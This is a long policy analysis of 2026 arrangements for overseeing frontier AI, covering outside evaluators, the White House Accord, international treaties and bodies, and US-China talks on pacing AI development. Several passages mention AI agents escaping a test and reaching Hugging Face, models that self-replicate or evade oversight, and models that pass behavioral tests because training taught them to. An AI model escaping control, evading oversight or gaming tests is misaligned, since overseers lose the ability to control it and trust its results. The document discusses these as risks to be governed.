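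*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A month later, Anthropic published its terms. Its promise not to veto publication removes one way to silence an evaluator, but the other complaints still apply. The arrangement holds mostly because Anthropic fears the embarrassment of ending METR's access.

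### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. This became a public dispute in October, when OpenAI announced on the 9th that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

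The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can assign someone to work with an evaluator and still forbid that person to share certain facts. Whichever account is correct, other employees may now say less to evaluators, because the limits are unclear and they could be fired for a mistake.

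Companies could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what staff may disclose. American law already prohibits banks from firing employees for reporting possible violations to a federal banking agency. AI researchers who talk to a private evaluator have no obvious equivalent protection, since the whistleblower protection in California's AI law doesn't cover such conversations.

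### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) The accord commits the companies to internal safety monitoring, outside audits, technical controls and board oversight. It had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

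| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance |

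The commitments are voluntary, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The schedule also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, does not require anyone to publish the results, and lets each company write its own minimum standards. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that certain documents exist, or it could go much further, as Anthropic has done with METR.

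The accord's main advantage is that six competitors have agreed to take the same steps by the same dates, so none falls behind by taking them. But these steps require little of the signatories, and the schedule does not limit how fast they may develop AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, although at the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, backed by fines, so companies that hire auditors now would have some practice by then.

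### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard by refusing payment, although it still needs the company to grant it access. It acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

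Accenture's independence is harder to defend. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the models it is helping to assess.

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about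 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution.

A government could do much the same for AI by charging developers a levy, assigning their auditors, and having another team repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organizations have the expertise to assess a frontier model, and many of their staff know people at the companies. The accord lets companies choose their own auditors, as Gujarat did before the experiment.

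### Tests that models outgrow

Repeating a measurement also requires a test that gives much the same result each time, which pollution inspectors have but AI evaluators often lack. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are usually too vague to verify or disprove. A model may also do well on a test of its behavior because its training taught it to pass such tests. She therefore wants evaluators to spend less time auditing claims and more time gathering new evidence, as scientists would.

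Even tests of ordinary ability go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so by late 2027 evaluators would need tasks that take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing three people on one such task would take about 20 weeks of work, compared with the 27 or so that METR's team spent on its whole assessment of Anthropic.

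Evaluators may have to rely more on other evidence, such as interviews, records of how a company uses its compute, and a direct count of the research that AI does without help. This evidence is harder to standardize, and it is the kind companies most want to keep confidential. An agreement that limited something evaluators can count, such as compute used for a specified purpose, would be easier to check than one that limited progress itself.

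### Certifying countries instead of companies

The arrangements at Anthropic and under the accord apply only within the United States. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to extend outside assessment to other countries without sending international inspectors into companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. It would certify countries, which would license and inspect their own developers.

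Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialized chips. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified. Developers can escape state and national laws by moving abroad, but under these restrictions they would lose customers and hardware if they did. Inspectors would mostly examine laws, budgets and enforcement records, so they would see far fewer secrets than METR did.

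Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national regulators, and governments impose the penalties. In May 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the United States decided that the regulator met the standards again.

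In finance, the Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering. Governments evaluate one another, and the task force publishes a "gray list" of countries that need to improve. Being listed can itself be expensive for a country, because banks and investors become wary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that gray-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

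A certified regulator can still fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration was among the most respected aviation regulators in the world when it let Boeing carry out much of the safety review of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and China grounded the model two days before the United States did. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could make a similar mistake, and nobody would notice by checking its budget and rulebook.

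The import ban would also be difficult to apply. A customs officer can identify an airline, but almost any product might have been designed or made using AI. Restricting chip sales is more practical because so few companies make advanced chips.

The largest problem is that the penalties work best against countries that need access to another country's market. Mexico could not ignore the United States, but few countries could get by if they banned American software. The United States might not qualify for certification now, since its federal government relies on a voluntary accord and only a few states have binding rules for frontier developers. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a country could keep its certificate while racing in its defense laboratories.

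## Agreements many states have already joined

Since 2023, governments have created agreements and institutions on AI, including a treaty on AI and human rights, a questionnaire for companies, a network of testing institutes, and a scientific panel and dialogue at the United Nations. China added an organization of its own in 2026. None of these limits how fast developers may advance. They are also weaker than a system for certifying countries' AI regulators, which no organization yet runs.

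### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Eleven nonmember countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, but China did not. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

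Four articles of the treaty adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) deal with disclosure. Under Article 8, countries must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", including ways to identify AI-generated content. Article 14 requires them to ensure that any system that could significantly affect human rights is documented and that authorized bodies receive the information. Where appropriate, the people affected must also receive enough information to contest a decision. Article 15 covers telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 16 requires countries to ensure that risks are identified and documented and, where appropriate, that systems are tested before first use. These duties can help someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected, but they don't give developers or governments a way to learn how far a rival has advanced.

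The articles apply fully to public authorities and their contractors. Each country chooses whether to apply them to other private companies or to take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway and the EU chose to apply them, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report that such measures can be voluntary, so a country could try to meet its obligation with something like the White House Accord.

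The convention excludes national defense, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, whoever carries them out. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even in a member country that applies the rules to private developers, a company could therefore spend most of a year developing a new frontier model outside the convention, as long as testing it didn't pose those risks.

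| Stage | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|
| January to March: the company trains the model | No |
| April: it tests the model in a sealed environment | No, unless the tests could interfere with rights |
| May to August: its researchers use the model to build the next one | Unclear |
| September: it releases the model to the public | Yes, in principle including the model's design and development |

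The four months of internal use matter most to a race. The convention never defines "made available for use", so the company could argue that a model used only by its own staff doesn't qualify. Even if a regulator disagreed, the duties concern harm to people's rights, and when a model writes training code for its successor, there is no obvious victim to notify. If the model escaped from its test in April and reached private data, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the research exemption would probably no longer apply. Article 25 also calls for governments to exchange information about risks arising in research, but only "as appropriate".

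SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that unclear wording is especially risky because private companies do so much of AI development.

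Governments report to one another rather than to an inspectorate. Each must tell a Conference of the Parties how it has applied the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Each must also name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Members settle disputes by negotiation, and there are no fines. Any member can leave with about three to four months' notice.

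The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. If four more countries, including at least three Council members, all ratified on December 10, 2026, the convention would take effect on April 1, 2027, and their first reports would be due by April 2029.

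### A questionnaire for companies

In 2023, the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports in its first round.

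The questions cover seven areas, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and spending on safety research. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks, for example, how a company tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, and whether it uses incident reports from other organizations. None of the areas covers the pace of development, and a company could probably answer every question truthfully without revealing what it was training. The form takes three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took months.

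The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" companies' answers, and tells companies to leave out anything confidential. Rivals who read a report therefore have little reason to speed up, but also little reason to believe that the company is holding back.

The second version, launched in May 2026, is mainly meant to attract more participants. The OECD (2026) simplified the form for small businesses and separated the questions for model developers from those for companies that only use AI. By late November 2026, 35 organizations had filed reports that year, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. No Chinese organization had filed one. Wider membership may spread good habits through the economy, but it does little to restrain a race among a few developers.

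### Government testing institutes

Some governments test models themselves. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network later dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

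For the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises tested models in several languages and the behavior of AI agents. A treaty that limited AI capability would need this slow technical work, because otherwise two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeded the limit.

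The British and American institutes went further in late 2024 and jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. Both companies gave access voluntarily, and the institutes published summaries of each model's abilities at about the time it came out.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that an order the president issued the following month offers the government up to 30 days with a model before release. But the order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and it is unclear whether the institute will get to test models under it. There is also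 no public sign that American officials would have to share their findings with the rest of the network.

### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit in 2024 produced the company pledges described earlier. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, again including the United States and China, signed a declaration. But it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

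The summits' most useful product may be the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the latest edition as the work of more than 100 independent experts, with advisers from over 30 countries.

The UN now also has a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report, published on July 1, assesses existing evidence. The panel has no power to inspect companies or demand their data. Tanner and colleagues highlight the panel's estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months,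 while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. But in an interview with UN News (2026), Ressa said that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the body to act, and she asked whether its member states would do so.

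Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The dialogue's purpose, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is to exchange practices and build common approaches, so it cannot bind anyone. The EU warned the meeting about a race to the bottom, while the American speaker emphasized adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first.

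### China's organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the signatories. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). When China ratified the agreement in November, its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

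China presents WAICO as a way to help developing countries build and use AI. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and mentions no duty to disclose information about frontier models. The statement, which covers the whole Shanghai conference, also urges leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence". Most governments have not come this close to calling for restraint, but the statement sets no limit and names nobody to check compliance.

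The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by June 2026. At its second summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favoring AI growth. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so membership in one does not rule out the other. But Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a July discussion feared the two groups would divide AI governance into American and Chinese camps.

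### Whether soft bodies lead to a treaty

The table sets out what information each arrangement produces.

| Arrangement | What it discloses | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | How governments apply it | Other members | National oversight bodies |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies' safety practices | The public | Nobody |
| Institute network | Test methods and some results | Members and the public | The institutes |
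| UN panel | A review of existing evidence | Governments and the public | The panel's own experts |
| UN dialogue | Governments' practices and views | Governments and other participants | Nobody |
| WAICO | No known duty to disclose | – | – |

Supporters of soft agreements can point to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, many of the same governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals that damage ozone. Agreed facts could matter even more in an AI race, since a scientific panel that two rival states both trust might persuade them to pause without inspections or fines. Soft agreements on AI have already influenced a binding treaty, as the Council of Europe's negotiators took their definition of AI from the OECD and drew on the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley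 Declaration.

But that binding text excludes defense, most unreleased models and anything a government links to national security. A treaty to slow a race would have to cover all three. A weak agreement can also stay weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still has no inspectors after half a century. And governments can cite their attendance at summits as evidence that they are acting.

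Yearly meetings are also slow. The panel estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can handle grows by a factor of three to eight between annual reports. It also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered a binding limit, so it is hard to argue that these bodies have displaced a treaty. The bodies are more likely to waste time than to block an agreement. According to the panel, the two countries hold about 90% of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, so a pact among all other countries would leave most frontier AI development unrestricted. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific,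 such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

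## The United States–China talks of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. The summit produced plans for a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. The results of that meeting are harder to establish because the information comes mostly from American officials.

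### Written commitments and spoken claims

The White House issued a fact sheet on the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House said the leaders would create a bilateral channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue had met by the Shenzhen summit.

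Beijing did not immediately comment on the AI channel, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both countries had agreed to the channel and to faster work on military crisis communications. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that, in public, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs.

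American officials claimed less in their spoken remarks. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump as saying he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Mills also writes that the two sides had agreed to discuss the incident channel, whereas the White House said they had agreed to establish it.

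After Shenzhen, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the phrase as "minimum guardrails", so the exact wording is uncertain.

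The most specific claim came the next day from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

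| Outcome | American source | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | White House statement | No immediate comment |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House statement | No immediate comment, though press reports describe both sides as agreeing |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks | AI should stay "always under human control" |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | No written confirmation |

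In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Bessent's version covers far more military activity but is much less well documented.

### What an incident channel can do

If a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know within hours whether this was an accident or an act of war. A communication channel between the two governments could help, but it would not oblige either to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted an obligation to communicate in 1971, when they promised in writing to notify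 each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

The US government might also have nothing to report, because developers can be slow to notice an escaped agent and state law may give them days to report it. For a channel to work, companies would therefore need to report to their own governments faster.

A notification also reveals something about the sender. In Ding's model, confidential reports are safer than public warnings because the rival never sees them, but these notifications go to the rival government. Even without technical details, a report that an agent escaped would suggest that someone had built an agent capable of escaping.

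### Four levels of agreement

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard verification is. He described four levels of possible agreement, from bans on narrow dangerous uses to full pacing. The table adds what each state would probably have to disclose.

| Level | What each state promises | What it would have to disclose |
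|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans | Not to use AI in specified dangerous ways | Little beyond a declaration |
| Testing before release | To test models for agreed dangers | Test methods, results, and proof that the released model is the one it tested |
| Speed limit on automated AI research | To limit how fast AI improves AI | Unreleased models, research computing, and how much of the work AI does |
| Full pacing | To limit the overall rate of progress | All large training runs and research programs, including military ones |

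Narrow bans are the easiest to agree on because states give up only things they mostly don't want to do, such as helping terrorists make a pathogen. However, a violation may become visible only after it does harm. Bessent's military understanding would be a narrow ban if the two governments wrote it down, but compliance would be hard to check, since an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is still technically involved.

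Testing before release is harder because the two governments have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Results also show a rival what a model can do, and a detailed test of a model's help with weapons could be useful to a weapon maker. The United States already offers voluntary government review of new models, and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* points out that China already reviews AI before deployment to control content and could easily adapt this system for safety. But the same article says the two countries are growing more suspicious of each other's products. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which they say allow American surveillance.

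A speed limit on automated research is hard to verify because outsiders can't see the work. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the company's acceleration only roughly, and it needed about a year of scores. A state that secretly advanced at twice the agreed rate could gain an extra year of progress before such a measurement exposed it. The United States would also need the legal power to make its companies obey. The speed limit that Amodei proposed for American law in November would provide some of that power.

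Full pacing has to cover automated research and everything else that produces progress, including bigger training runs, better data and ideas that leave no physical trace. Under a limit on automated research alone, a country could still try to catch up by building more data centers or hiring more researchers. Full pacing would restrict those routes too, so a country that was behind when it signed might stay behind.

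### Why the side that is behind might refuse

China would be signing any agreement with less computing power than the United States. According to the UN panel, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio of the two countries' total computing power at ten to one in November 2025.

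Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. For the state that is behind, this depends on how it weighs the danger of racing against the disadvantage of staying second.

A simple example shows the tradeoff. Let a safe first place be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe second place v. Suppose the laggard has a 20% chance of overtaking the leader if both race, and that an agreement would remove the danger but keep the ranking as it is. If r is the risk that a race ends in disaster, the laggard prefers the agreement when

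v ≥ (1 − r)(0.2 + 0.8v).

| Value of a safe second place (v) | Smallest risk at which the laggard prefers an agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 44% |

The leader prefers the agreement at any level of risk because the agreement guarantees it first place. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds for both states in this example only if China fears a race enough or does not much mind coming second. Even then, each side would need to know that the other was complying.

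Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China, like the skeptics in America, has to become "properly scared" of AI. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In the example, China would still prefer to race if it accepted a figure of exactly 10% and valued second place at 0.5. Washington might therefore have to offer China something else or threaten it.

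### Threatening to throttle trade

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual deal.

If China values second place at 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 20%, racing is worth about 0.29 to it and an agreement 0.20. A threatened trade penalty worth more than 0.09 would make signing the better choice. The main weakness of this threat is that it would leave China worse off than if it had raced without the threat, so China would have a reason to leave the agreement as soon as the threat weakened. A payment worth 0.09 would make up the difference without creating this resentment. The United States might be able to afford one, since an agreement raises its own payoff from about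 0.67 to 1 in this example.

China can also put trade pressure on the United States. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that the American chip companies Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have each earned more revenue in China than in the United States. Beijing has its own export controls, including the rare earth restrictions it introduced in 2025. In Shenzhen, the two governments agreed to extend a trade truce that was due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance. A serious threat to restrict trade would put that truce at risk.

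### Chips as leverage

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit. Supporters of these controls have different goals. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States could control in keeping China from closing the gap. On that view, the controls are valuable because they keep China behind, so the United States should not trade them away. Negotiators could use them as leverage only if they were willing to relax them in return for restraint.

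Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new data centers the two countries can build, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity. Even such a simple limit could either preserve the American lead or shrink it. The table shows three versions of the limit, each lasting three years, for a leader that starts with 50 units of computing capacity and a laggard that starts with 10.

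| Rule | Leader after three years | Laggard after three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new capacity | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Each may grow 20% a year | 86 | 17 | 5 to 1 |
| Each may add 10 units a year | 80 | 40 | 2 to 1 |

China would have a much better reason to accept equal additions than equal growth rates. But it could use its allowance only if it had enough chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent. Even a generous allowance might be of little use to China while the controls stayed in place. If Washington lifted them, it would lose leverage that would be slow to rebuild once China had the chips.

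Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping export controls out of the safety talks. Technical experts would meet regularly to share information and research on risk, without trading concessions. Limits on release might follow once some trust has returned. This avoids the dispute over chips but gives up the most obvious thing Washington could offer China in exchange for slowing down.

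### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI that copies itself without human control, evades oversight or enables a biological attack. They would then choose early warning signs and decide in advance which kinds of development must slow or stop when those signs appear. This would not require broad agreement or a permanent limit on the speed of AI development.

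Wagman's possible warning signs include a rapid increase in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual growth in computing. Outsiders might see the growth in computing, but they would need access to a company's research to see the other signs. Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect and wants cheating to be detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying is the better choice.

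Her design could offer the side that is behind more than a simple freeze would, depending on who has to stop. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and reaches a warning sign first. If only that developer had to stop, a Chinese rival could catch up during a six-month pause, so China would gain a great deal and the United States would have little reason to sign. If developers in both countries had to stop, the Americans would keep their lead, and China would gain only protection from a catastrophe. A compromise might let the developer that is behind continue until it was within an agreed distance of the leader, but it would need to know how far ahead the leader was. As the race models suggest, that knowledge could also encourage it to speed up.

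Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which puts pressure on countries through its gray list. An AI pact would have difficulty creating similar pressure, because few countries are in a position to shun the United States or China. If one side cheated, the penalty would probably be that the other side resumed racing.

The new dialogue could prepare parts of such a pact before the two governments agree to it. Fist and Khan's think tank, the Institute for Progress, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification methods. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty from the September talks but wanted the two governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. China could gain from these discussions, and the two governments could hold them without China accepting second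 place or the United States giving up its lead.

### Whether either state would slow down

Some observers doubt that the two leaders will go this far. Before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) expressed this doubt in its headline but added, "Don't count them out either." After the summit, analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that AI posed a shared risk but that competition still loomed over the relationship.

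Trump's refusal to change regulation and the lack of any limit in the accounts of either summit support the pessimists' view. American developers are not offering to pause first either. In December, Amodei said he would support a pause only if it was verifiable and included China, and he warned against a delay by the United States alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). If China sets the same condition, one side would still have to propose a joint pause.

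Governments can change their positions, as the Soviet Union did on missile inspections. But that change took years, which would be far too long at the speed AI is now advancing.

### Whether a deal would give away the American lead

Others worry that the United States would slow down and lose the race. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. As an American developer, Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

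According to Astral Codex Ten, the American advantage is large enough that the United States could adopt safety rules without losing the race. This is plausible for tests and paperwork but less convincing for a long pause. Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by only months despite China's having less compute, so an American pause that China did not match could quickly erase the lead.

A mutual agreement is less dangerous if inspectors catch cheating in time. If the American lead were six months and China secretly kept developing AI during a pause, the United States would have less than six months to discover this and restart. A narrower lead would require faster detection.

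Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

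Chinese scholars also point to Anthropic's business interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares. These motives don't make the danger less real, but Xiang identifies a real problem with the offer, which would require China to accept a widening gap now in return for a possible agreement later.

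### Whether "race" is the right word

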